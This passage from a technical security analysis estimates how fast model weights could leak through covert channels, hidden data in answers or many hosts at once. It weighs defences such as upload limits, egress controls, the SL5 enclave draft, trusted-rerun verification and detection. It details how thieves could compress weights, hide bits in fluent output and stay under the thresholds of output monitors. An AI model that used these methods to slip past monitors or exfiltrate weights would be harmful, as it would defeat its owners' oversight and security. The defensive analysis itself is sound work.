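| 10,000 | 1.6 seconds | 12.7 years | 16% |
| 63,400 | 0.25 seconds | 2 years | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 seconds | 46 days | 100% |

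The break-even rate is about 63,400 bits per second, the size of the model divided by the number of seconds in two years. Below that rate, the thief cannot get the whole file while it is still useful.

The thresholds in the old Defense Department guideline work poorly for both a large model and a page of text. A thief using a channel at the guideline's upper limit of 100 bits per second would have less than a five-hundredth of the model after two years. But a channel just below 0.1 bits per second, which the guideline lets developers ignore, could leak a page of text in about two days.

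Most of the measured channels between partitions that take turns on a core are far below the break-even rate. The channel through the kernel's code in the cache, at 395 bits per second, would need about 320 years to leak the model. The channel through the first-level data cache on the RISC-V prototype would need about 150 years at its measured rate, but only about one year at the 128,000 bits per second that a better encoding might achieve.

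Partitions that run at the same time are a bigger problem. Leaking the weights through the shared cache on Apple's M1 chip would take just over two years at the channel's lower speed and less than four months at its higher one. If an owner lets untrusted software run alongside the model on hardware like this, the size of the weights alone is not enough protection.

### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises:

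- The thief needs most of the bits in the file.
- The total rate has a known upper limit.
- The weights lose their value over time.
- Nothing smaller would serve the thief as well.

The argument that a slow channel matters less is stronger for weights than for many other large secrets, because the thief needs most of the bits. In Gligor's example of 10,000 satellite images, the thief gained a complete, usable image every 200 seconds. A model, however, passes data through all its layers to produce each answer, so a copy with half the layers missing is generally useless. The thief may have nothing of value until the transfer is nearly complete. But a thief inside the weights partition may be able to compress the weights first, and so send fewer bits than the file contains.

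The limit on the total rate has to cover every channel on every machine that holds a copy of the weights, and it has to stay in force for the whole two years. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second network link could carry the model in 67 minutes, so a single lapse of about an hour could leak nearly all of it.

The model's useful life is the least certain number. If the weights stay valuable for ten years instead of two, the break-even rate falls from 63,400 to about 12,700 bits per second. But a thief who needs 23 months to steal a model with a two-year life has only one month left to use it. An owner could allow for some of this uncertainty by limiting how much of the model may leak. For example, limiting the leak to a tenth of the model in two years means a total rate of no more than 6,340 bits per second.

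A slow channel matters less for a large model only if nothing smaller would meet the thief's needs, which depends on what else is on the machine. A decryption key or a small adapter may give the thief much of what they want, and its leak time has to be calculated separately.

If a premise is wrong, the formula still works, but the owner has to change the numbers in it. The required bits are fewer if the thief can use a smaller substitute, the total rate is higher if the owner forgot to count a machine, and the useful life is longer if the thief is willing to wait.

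### The lower of two rates

A covert channel between partitions delivers data only to another partition on the same machine. In the example machine, a hostile program in the weights partition might signal to the diagnostic tool through the cache, but the tool still has to get the data out of the building. Its only permitted route is through the network partition, to which it may write reports. The thief therefore receives data at the speed of the covert channel or of that route, whichever is slower.

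| Channel between partitions (bits per second) | Exit from the building (bits per second) | Rate at which the thief receives data | Time to steal the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000,000 | 100 | 1,270 years |
| 2,900,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 2,900,000 | 16 days |
| 2,900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12.7 years |

The tool could also store what it receives and wait for a better way out, such as a disk that an engineer carries out of the building. The thief then gets whatever the channel has delivered by that time, up to the capacity of the disk. Storing data can get around a limit that covers only the network, though it does not speed up the channel.

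No search method can show that an analyst has found every channel between partitions. Limiting each internal channel can therefore leave some unlimited, but a limit at the exit also applies to the channels the analyst missed. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack.

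The limit on outgoing data also covers data hidden in the model's answers. Even a perfect separation kernel would not block that data, because the answers leave by an approved route.

### Greenblatt's upload limits

In 2024, Greenblatt argued for capping the total data that leaves the servers running a model, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The cap is meant to be low enough that an attacker could not extract the weights over the network even with full control of those servers. It would still have to allow enough data out to serve customers.

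The proposal therefore depends on how much text a model produces over its lifetime compared with its own size. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Under a common rule called Chinchilla scaling, developers train a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Greenblatt expected a company's best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly far fewer, because heavier use would justify training a better model. Many of those tokens are users' questions, which do not have to leave the data centre.

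Greenblatt concluded that the total output would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model, which is still a wide range. If the output were a thousand times larger, a cap that allowed normal business would also let a thief take the model many times over. Much of the proposal is therefore about sending less data.

The main method uses a second, weaker model whose theft would matter little. Copies of it run inside and outside the protected data centre. The weaker model predicts what the strong model will write, and the protected side sends only the information needed to correct its predictions. Tokens that the weaker model predicts well require almost no data to be sent. The company could also keep rejected drafts and the strong model's internal reasoning inside the data centre, and give researchers who use the model heavily a workplace on site.

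Greenblatt illustrated the scale with GPT-6, then two generations away, and assumed that its compressed weights would take up 100 terabytes. Suppose the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 8 × 10^14 tokens in all. The amount of data sent would depend on the compression:

| Bits sent per token | Total data sent | Compared with the 100-terabyte model |
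|---|---|---|
| 16.6 (no compression) | 1,660 terabytes | 17 times as large |
| 1 | 100 terabytes | The same size |
| 0.1 | 10 terabytes | One tenth |

Rinberg and colleagues calculate the uncompressed figure from the size of a typical token vocabulary. The other two figures are Greenblatt's estimates. In a small experiment for the proposal, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token with early open models. Greenblatt thought that reaching 0.1 would probably take further measures, such as training the strong model to write text that the weaker one can easily predict.

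The calculation also depends on the model being very large. Even at 0.1 bits per token, the same books would amount to 20 times the size of the 500-gigabyte model. A smaller model might have less work, but its output would not necessarily shrink in proportion.

Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that the proposal could cheaply force attackers to break the data centre's physical security to get the weights, and about a 60% chance that upload limits and compression would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. Greenblatt described these as guesses by someone who was not a security expert, made after 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion. They are better read as a reason to investigate the idea than as evidence that it works.

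The proposed data centre has a single entrance for people, power and cables. Several independent devices, preferably from different manufacturers, count the data on the outgoing cable. The cable is too slow to carry the weights in a reasonable time, so it limits how fast data can leave even if the counting fails. The company could also regularly reorder the model's internal parts in ways that do not change its answers. A thief who copied the file in pieces would then have to work out how the pieces fit together, or send more data.

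Covert channels matter at this exit too, because a device that counts bytes does not count the information in the timing of messages. Greenblatt thought it should be possible to keep such leaks negligible, but perhaps only if the computers that operate the cable are secure. A slow leak here would make little difference to the security of the weights. The channel worked out earlier, with signals of 10 and 20 milliseconds, carries 69 bits per second, about a thousandth of the break-even rate. Finer timing could carry more, so the owner still has to measure the channel.

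An upload limit does not stop someone who controls the servers from having the model do unmonitored work there and taking away only the results. Greenblatt considered this less serious than theft of the weights but still capable of causing "huge problems". An upload limit also does not prevent physical theft, such as smuggling out a storage device.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and suggests also limiting transfers between components inside the data centre. In the example machine, an internal limit might apply to the permitted flow from the weights partition to the network partition. It would not slow a covert channel through the cache, which bypasses that flow.

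Rinberg and colleagues propose stricter limits for more capable models. In their design, the most capable model only answers yes-or-no questions from a smaller model, which writes the full reply. They tested this with ten questions per problem, so the larger model sent ten bits for each. Among problems that the smaller model had failed and the larger one could solve, the smaller model then got 23 to 72% right on the easier sets and 7 to 38% on the harder ones.

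But the small model often did almost as well when it answered its own questions. For example, on a set of programming problems, it recovered 37.9% of its failures with the large model's answers and 36.4% with its own. Much of the gain evidently came from the extra checking. A limit this strict would therefore protect the large model but remove most of the benefit of running it.

### Anthropic's egress controls

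In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. These were among more than 100 security controls it applied when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that because the weights are so large, limiting the rate at which data can leave gives the defender an advantage.

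Anthropic's fuller account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the measure as more unusual and experimental than the others. The company aimed to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Setting the limits also forced it to find out how data were leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. Anthropic saw the controls as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

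This approach relies on detection, so the limit depends on how quickly the company notices a theft rather than how long the weights stay useful. If Anthropic could be sure of detecting and stopping a theft within 30 days, the break-even rate for the 500-gigabyte model would be about 1.5 million bits per second. That is 24 times the rate for a two-year life, and much easier to meet. But a thief who stays within normal traffic levels may not trigger a bandwidth alarm, and would then have much longer than 30 days.

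Anthropic listed egress controls first among the notable security measures in its February 2026 risk report. According to the report, these controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Two terabytes would take four times as long to steal as the model in the running example. Anthropic excluded nation-states with new methods of attack and insiders with access to the weights from the scope of these protections.

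*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic as a company that uses egress limits to get strong guarantees against theft. Anthropic itself claims less and does not state the actual limits, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a leak would take or tell whether the controls would stop a patient thief.

### The SL5 draft and its weight enclaves

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed requirement written in the style of an official standard. The non-profit SL5 Task Force published this preliminary draft in March 2026. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report for security that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The draft envisages operations on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with budgets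 of up to $1 billion.

The draft confines all work on the protected models to a network with no outside connections. This network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated segments for systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only tested and signed code. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave, and experiments that AI models design run elsewhere in the network.

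The draft makes the size argument in its guidance on SC-7(10), the NIST catalogue's control on preventing exfiltration. Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. The limit is supposed to prevent theft of the weights even if nobody notices the attempt, and monitoring and detection are additional measures. This is stricter than Anthropic's approach, because the owner has to compare how long the weights would take to leak with how long they will be useful.

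The requirement depends on the stated assumption that the models are "substantially larger" than the outputs that must cross the boundary. If they are not, the organisation needs other controls. The draft suggests reducing the output by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or sending only a plan for an experiment that less capable models then carry out.

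The draft leaves organisations to set the limit according to the size of the model and the threats they expect, and an appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question. For the running example, the formula gives a maximum of 63,400 bits per second, enough for about 3,800 tokens of uncompressed text per second. If the owner assumes that a thief could compress the weights tenfold and would still want them after ten years, the maximum falls to about 1,300 bits per second, or fewer than 80 tokens per second, which might be enough for one or two conversations at a time.

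Such a limit would be unworkable for a public chat service without strong compression. It is more realistic for the draft's main use case, a company whose models do AI research internally, because most of the data can stay inside the enclave. Anything that left the enclave would still be on a network with no outside connection, so an attacker would also need a way out of that network. Under the lower-of-two-rates rule, the attacker could then steal data no faster than the slower of the two routes allows.

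Some legitimate transfers, such as copying the model to another site, are too large for the limit. The draft requires staff to move these on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical media. Using physical media also creates a way to take out the whole model at once, and the security of this route depends partly on a short encryption key.

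The draft's own list of controls omits SC-31, the NIST control for covert channel analysis, but the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It includes side-channel attacks among the threats, and most controls from existing high-security baselines are expected to apply as well, so the omission does not mean that the analysis was considered unnecessary. The plan is to build the complete standard on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which draws on FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253, two sets of requirements for US government systems. But NIST's high baseline also omits SC-31, so an organisation that wants a covert channel analysis of its weight enclaves should ask for one explicitly.

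## How do many machines, compression and ordinary outputs weaken the size argument?

One machine leaking 100 bits per second would need 1,270 years to leak the 500-gigabyte model, but ten thousand machines leaking at that rate each could do it in 46 days. Compressing the weights first might cut that to a few days. The answers a model sends to its users are a bigger risk, because they carry far more data than the covert channels measured so far.

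### Many machines leaking at once

A thief who controls many hosts can have each one send a different part of the file. With 10,000 hosts, each sends only 50 megabytes, and the thief succeeds within two years if their combined rate reaches the break-even figure of 63,400 bits per second.

| Rate per host (bits per second) | Total from 10,000 hosts | Time to leak the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 127 years |
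| 1 | 10,000 | 12.7 years |
| 6.3 | 63,400 | 2 years |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 46 days |

The old Defense Department guideline allows a channel of 10 bits per second if slowing it down would reduce performance too much. Such a channel is no threat to the weights on a single host, but channels of that speed on 10,000 hosts would together leak the model in 463 days.

On every host, the thief needs a hostile program in the weights partition and a receiver in another partition. One infected software update might install both on all the hosts, since an owner usually runs the same software on each of them. Every receiver also needs a way to get its data out of the building.

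Using more hosts shortens the theft but does not reduce the total time the hostile programs have to run. At 100 bits per second, that total is about 463,000 host-days, whether the thief uses 1,000 hosts or 10,000. If the owner has a one-in-a-million chance per day of noticing the program on any given host, the chance of noticing it at least once before the theft is complete is about 37% in both cases. After one discovery, the owner can search all the other hosts.

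If the hosts can reach an ordinary network, the theft can be over before anyone reacts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. At one gigabit per second, each server could send its 50-megabyte share in less than half a second, and an alarm that monitors each server separately might not detect anything unusual.

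Splitting the model among many hosts doesn't speed up the theft if there is a cap at the building's exit, because all the parts have to pass through it. With a cap of 10,000 bits per second, the theft takes 12.7 years. But the caps on separate buildings add up. If the owner runs the model in ten buildings, each with that cap, a thief can take it in 463 days, so the owner has to divide one total cap among all the sites.

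### Compressing the weights before sending them

The size argument assumes that the thief must send all 4 × 10^12 bits. Companies often compress models to run them more cheaply, typically by up to four times, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training, which allows much heavier compression. Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024) reported compression of up to 16 times. Their later paper with two colleagues, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, reported 16 to 100 times.

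Their method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical groups. They tried it on two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They retrained the copies degraded by this compression, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | Exam score (original) |
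|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 (56.5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 (56.5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 (56.5) |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 (70.5) |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 (70.5) |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 (70.5) |

The best result is 1.15 bits per parameter, for the smaller model. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but it works out at 14-fold. The repair took about a billion tokens of training text, roughly 0.01% of what the original training used.

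The exam score understates the damage, though. When predicting ordinary web text, the repaired copy gave the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, perhaps partly because it got only a twentieth as much retraining.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker. It comes mainly from Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, which Brown and colleagues compressed by a factor of 160. They measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not test whether the model still worked. Larger models in one family were easier to compress by this measure, so a leading model might compress better than the small ones they tested. Nobody has yet shown that a model still works after 100-fold compression, but an owner should allow for it.

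All these figures are relative to weights stored at 16 bits each. If the 500-gigabyte model already uses 8 bits per weight, "16 times" compression shrinks the file only by a factor of 8.

| Compression of the 500-gigabyte file | 10,000 hosts at 100 bits per second | 10,000 hosts at 1 bit per second | Break-even total rate for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 days | 12.7 years | 63,400 |
| 8 times | 5.8 days | 1.6 years | 7,900 |
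| 16 times | 2.9 days | 9.5 months | 4,000 |
| 100 times | 11 hours | 46 days | 630 |

With 100-fold compression, 10,000 hosts could leak the whole model within two years at only 0.06 bits per second each, a rate the old guideline lets developers ignore. A single host leaking 100 bits per second would still take 12.7 years with the same compression, so the size argument is much stronger for one machine than for a fleet.

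The thief has to run the compression on the compromised hosts, where the extra work might attract attention. Brown and colleagues did not account for this in their estimates.

Two of the three defences that Brown and colleagues tried were weak. Training a model to be harder to compress added only 3 to 10% to its compressed size, which would lengthen a 2.9-day theft by a few hours. The other was to rearrange the weights regularly, as Greenblatt's proposal for Redwood Research suggested. A thief can use standard mathematics to bring the rearranged pieces back into a common form, and Brown and colleagues recovered a single layer this way with little effort. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so rearranging the weights might still slow a thief.

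The researchers thought the most promising defence was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short round of further training. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. Heavy compression discards fine detail in the weights, which might damage the mark. A watermark does not slow the theft, but one that survives can help the owner prove where a stolen copy came from and find the leak.

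### Hiding data in the model's answers

A separation kernel has to let the model's answers out, and a thief who controls the host can hide data in them. Rinberg (2026), in *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. That is roughly 93 million bits per second, 32 times the speed of the fastest cache channel described earlier. A thief who could use all of it would copy out the 500-gigabyte model in 12 hours. The estimate is rough, but a reader who worked from published token counts estimated one to ten terabytes a day for each data centre.

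No thief could use all of that traffic for long. Another reader pointed out that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and Rinberg agreed. Greenblatt likewise expected attackers to get only a small fraction of the traffic, because users notice when answers become strange. But a small fraction is enough, because stealing the model within two years requires only 0.68 gigabytes a day, or 0.07% of a terabyte.

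Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who opens fake accounts and collects data hidden in the answers they receive. They assumed 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with data hidden in a tenth of the output. Together the accounts would receive about 55,600 bits of hidden data per second, slightly less than the break-even rate. The 500-gigabyte model would take 833 days to leak, or 52 days with 16-fold compression.

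The model also gives the defender a 0.1% chance of discovering the theft each day. On that assumption, the thief would finish undetected 43% of the time without compression and 95% with it. The real chance of discovery probably rises with the number of accounts, but the model doesn't include this effect.

Images make the problem much worse. If each account also received one image a day, the uncompressed model would leak in 16 days. An owner who wants to rely on the size of the weights should therefore keep image, audio and video generation on machines that do not hold the main model.

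Compressing the answers, as Greenblatt proposed, would give the owner more time to notice a theft. Rinberg and colleagues shrank real chatbot answers to about 9% of their original size without changing a word. At that ratio, a terabyte of answers a day would become 90 gigabytes. If the owner lowered the cap to match, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 5.6 days to steal the weights instead of 12 hours.

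To catch a thief who hides in normal traffic, the owner has to examine what the answers contain. Karvonen, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), suggested running a small language model over all outgoing data and blocking anything that does not look like natural text. This would stop a thief from sending raw weights, but it would do much less against data hidden in fluent sentences, which also look natural.

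### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

The owner can run a stricter check by working out what the model should have written. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If a trusted server runs the same model with the same question and seed, it should pick the same tokens. A thief who hides data by changing tokens makes the original output differ from the trusted server's.

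Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues built their 2025 paper on this idea. They assume the attacker fully controls the inference server, which runs the model for customers, and writes some of the users' questions. A secure log records every question, answer and seed. A separate verification server then reruns a random sample of them. This takes less computing time than producing the answers did, because the verification server already has the full text and can check every token in one pass.

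Even an honest server's output occasionally differs from a rerun, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are, and this can change which token is picked. In the team's experiments, rounding could affect about 2% of tokens. The verification server therefore estimates how likely an honest server was to pick each token with that seed. It treats a token as dangerous if that likelihood is very low and the model gave the token a low rank.

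The attacker can then hide data only in choices the check would accept. The team counted those choices at every position to get an upper limit on how much data any method could hide. They tested four models with 500 real user questions each. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion parameters, the limit was under 0.5% of what the tokens could otherwise carry, which would slow a thief down by a factor of more than 200.

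The baseline for this comparison is a thief who uses the full capacity of every token, which would turn the answers into gibberish. For a thief who was already hiding data in fluent text, the loss would be smaller than a factor of 200.

The paper's example is a one-terabyte model with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, for which the check extends the theft from about one day to more than 200. These figures are consistent only if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, and at 1,000 gigabits a day the theft would take eight days even without the check.

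The abstract also gives the rate of false alarms as below 10^-2, or 1%, while the main text gives 10^-2 %, a hundred times lower. The rate applies to each token, so with 500-token answers an honest server would cause about five false alarms per answer at the higher rate and about one false alarm in every 20 answers at the lower.

With a terabyte of traffic a day, the check would extend the theft of the 500-gigabyte model from 12 hours to about 100 days. With 16-fold compression, the theft would take about six days. Both times are well within the two-year life, so the check alone does not restore the size argument for a company with that much traffic. To make the theft take at least two years, the company would have to limit the protected model's output to about 137 gigabytes of text a day, or about 9 gigabytes if it allows for compression.

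The check also assumes that the owner can trust the verification server, the log and the random numbers, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will rerun, and that there are no side channels, including timing. A thief who signals through the delay between messages would pass the check with perfect text, so the owner still needs a covert channel analysis of the host and its network connection.

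Busy commercial systems may give attackers more cover than the laboratory did. When the team sent one question to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on the team's own hardware.

The paper left open how to combine suspicious tokens into a decision to raise the alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token, on simulated streams of 250 answers. The rule missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seeds, because that thief used only tokens the model ranked highly. It also raised the alarm on at least 98% of the honest streams.

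The paper's own method combines evidence across answers into a score, which rises when an answer contains a difference that rounding rarely causes and falls when it does not. The method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided honest traffic keeps behaving as it did during calibration. In every stream, it caught the thief who lacked the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms.

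A thief who knows the seeds can imitate honest variation more closely. On one model, the method caught such a thief in every stream at 0.026 hidden bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it didn't catch the thief in any stream, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest reruns of that model differ more often.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that rates this low could slow the theft of a whole model enough to protect it, but this is doubtful for a large provider. If the provider's daily terabyte of text is about 200 billion tokens, 0.030 bits per token gives about 70,000 bits per second. At that rate, the 500-gigabyte model would leak in about 1.8 years, or 41 days with 16-fold compression. The thief would have to tamper with every answer, and a monitor that checks millions of answers might detect this better than one that checks 250. Even so, the leak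 rate is too close to the break-even rate for an owner to rely on it for protection.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

There is little evidence that a model's useful life is two years, or any other figure. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues say that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be valuable to the thief, but they offer no measurements. Karvonen used the date the developer retires the model as the deadline.

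A model's retirement is a doubtful deadline because the stolen weights work as well afterwards as before. A more relevant deadline is when the thief could get an equally good model another way. A rival company may soon train a comparable one. A criminal group that wants help with cyberattacks without the developer's safeguards has to wait until someone releases an equally capable model for anyone to download. The owner could estimate that wait from how long freely available models took to match its earlier ones.

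A thief who wants to study the weights for weaknesses has a different deadline, because the stolen copy stays useful for as long as people rely on that model or on later models that share its flaws.

The table shows the highest total leak rate, in bits per second, that would keep the 500-gigabyte model safe for different useful lives.

| Useful life | No compression | 16-fold compression | 100-fold compression |
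|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 253,000 | 15,800 | 2,500 |
| 2 years | 63,400 | 4,000 | 630 |
| 10 years | 12,700 | 790 | 130 |

Assuming the model has a useful life of ten years instead of six months lowers the safe rate by a factor of 20, while assuming 100-fold compression lowers it by a factor of 100. An owner setting a limit therefore gains more from finding out how far the model compresses than from a better forecast of its useful life. The owner can test this by compressing a copy of the model inside the protected network, retraining it and measuring how well it works.

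## Which small secrets can a slow channel still give away?

In two years, a channel of one bit per second can carry about 63 million bits, or 8 megabytes. That is 0.0016% of the 500-gigabyte model, but enough for about 250,000 encryption keys. The size of the weights therefore protects them only if nothing smaller on the machine would be as useful to a thief. Keys, passwords, research ideas and some adapters (small sets of extra parameters that change how a large model behaves) can leak through channels that the old Defense Department guideline allows.

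The table assumes eight bits per character of prose or code, 40 characters per line of code, and 16 bits per adapter parameter.

| Secret | Bits | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, one of 16 | 4 | 40 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Random 12-character password | 79 | 13 minutes | 79 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Adapter with 13 parameters | 208 | 35 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 2 seconds |
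| Encryption key | 256 | 43 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| Research idea in 300 characters | 2,400 | 6.7 hours | 40 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 30,000 lines of code | 9.6 million | 3 years | 111 days | 27 hours |
| Adapter with 4.2 million parameters | 67 million | 21 years | 2.1 years | 7.8 days |
| Version difference, 0.5% of the model file | 2 × 10^10 | 6,300 years | 630 years | 6.3 years |

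### Keys to weights the thief already has

A thief who steals an encrypted disk or backup containing the whole model needs only the key to read it. If some machine still holds that key, the covert channel has to carry 256 bits instead of the 4 × 10^12 bits for the whole model.

Encrypted copies may also be easier to steal because some of them leave the protected site, for example on the physical media that the SL5 draft prescribes for large transfers. Thiergart and colleagues require physical safeguards for these media. They also require protected cabling for all traffic that leaves an enclave's secure area, even if it is encrypted. The usual US rules for secure facilities require such cabling only for unencrypted traffic.

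Re-encrypting the remaining copies under a new key does not protect a stolen copy, which still opens with the old key. The owner has to keep the old key secret for as long as the weights are worth having or, better, destroy it. If each disk has its own key and the owner erases that key once the disk has arrived, a hostile program that gets into the host later will not find it, although a program that was already there could have copied it.

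A thief who has enough of a key can find the rest by trying every possibility. Each leaked bit halves the number of possible keys, so a thief with 200 bits of a 256-bit key has 2^56, or about 7 × 10^16, left to try. A thousand processors that each test a billion keys a second would get through them in 20 hours. For a 128-bit key, a leak of only 72 bits leaves the same number to try. If 128 bits of a 256-bit key leak, 2^128 possibilities remain, which is far too many to search.

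Errors on the channel don't help the owner much either. Suppose 1% of the bits arrive flipped and the thief doesn't know which ones. About 95% of the time, the received key will have five errors or fewer, and the thief can try all of the roughly 9 billion possible corrections on the stolen copy.

An owner who wants no more than 128 bits of a key to leak in two years must limit the channel to one bit every 5.7 days. That is about 49,000 times slower than 0.1 bits per second, and the measurements described earlier fall far short of confirming so low a rate. The channel through seL4's kernel code still carried 0.3 bits per second under time protection, which would leak a 256-bit key in 14 minutes. A rate limit is therefore the wrong defence for a key, and the owner should instead keep the key where untrusted software cannot reach it, for instance in separate hardware.

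Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* (2025) reports on VMScape, a recent attack on ordinary cloud software in which a hostile virtual machine reads the memory of the host program that runs it. On an AMD Zen 4 processor, the attack leaked 32 bytes, or 256 bits, per second. At that speed, leaking the 500-gigabyte model would take about 495 years, while leaking a 256-bit key would take one second. The ETH Zurich researchers extracted a disk encryption key, which according to SecurityWeek took 1,092 seconds, including the time to find it. They also found that clearing the branch predictor at selected moments stops the attack with little slowdown in common cases.

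An attacker outside the partition can spend longer finding a key than copying it. *Extracting Secrets from Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2019) discusses an earlier attack that could copy all of a virtual machine's memory but gave no way to know in advance where the keys were. Copying 64 gigabytes of memory at 256 bits per second would take 63 years. A cooperating sender inside the partition can instead search the memory at full speed and send only the key.

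### The small message criterion

A channel with zero capacity can still deliver a short message, as transient channels do. Moskowitz and Kang give another example, a channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 ticks.

The channel's capacity is zero, the limit of n / (2^n − 1) as n grows. Yet it delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error. If a tick lasts one millisecond, the channel can deliver 35 bits in 13 months, but 36 bits would take longer than the two years. It is useless for stealing a 256-bit key, but 35 bits are more than enough for a six-digit code or a command.

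Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It defines what the owner will tolerate by the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to send, and how accurately it arrives. For example, an owner might rule that no channel may deliver 128 bits of a key within two years, even with a tenth of the bits wrong. The owner can tighten the rule for more sensitive secrets. Moskowitz and Kang don't recommend particular values.

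They wanted such a rule because they believed that practical high-assurance systems can never be entirely free of covert channels. Australia's DST Group, a defence research agency, considers it reasonable to say that nobody can eliminate these channels without significant operational costs. If some leakage is unavoidable, the owner has to decide how much of each secret may leak, and cannot do so from a single capacity figure for the machine.

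### Adapters

Companies often adapt a large model to a task without changing its weights. The standard method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each matrix W of the base model as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A is 4,096 by 8 and B is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers. An adapter for two matrices in each of 32 layers has 64 such pairs, or 4.2 million parameters, which take up 67 million bits at 16 bits each. A channel of 100 bits per second could leak the adapter in 7.8 days, but at 1 bit per second it would take 2.1 years, slightly longer than the useful life in the running example.

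*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes far smaller adapters. The method breaks each matrix of the base model into its main components and trains only a handful of numbers to recombine them. All the matrices can share these numbers. The rest of the adapter is a set of fixed random matrices, which a thief who knows the method could regenerate from a short seed.

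They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table gives average scores on six sets of maths problems.

| Parameters trained | Bits, at 16 per parameter | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 208 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 3,136 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 1.2 × 10^11 | 55.2 |

Thirteen parameters, which take up fewer bits than an encryption key, gave about two thirds of the improvement. The first and last rows come from another team's paper, so the comparison is approximate. The headline result, 91% on a set of school word problems called GSM8K, is harder to interpret because the starting score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results table. The gain was therefore either 15 points or about 3.

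Updates this small are possible partly because rewards carry little information. If each answer is marked only right or wrong, one attempt yields at most one bit. In the GSM8K training, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, so all the rewards together contained at most 90,000 bits. If a company made a billion attempts, the rewards would contain at most a billion bits, or 0.025% of the 500-gigabyte file. This limit is theoretical, since a thief who stole only the rewards would also need the same problems and would have to repeat the training.

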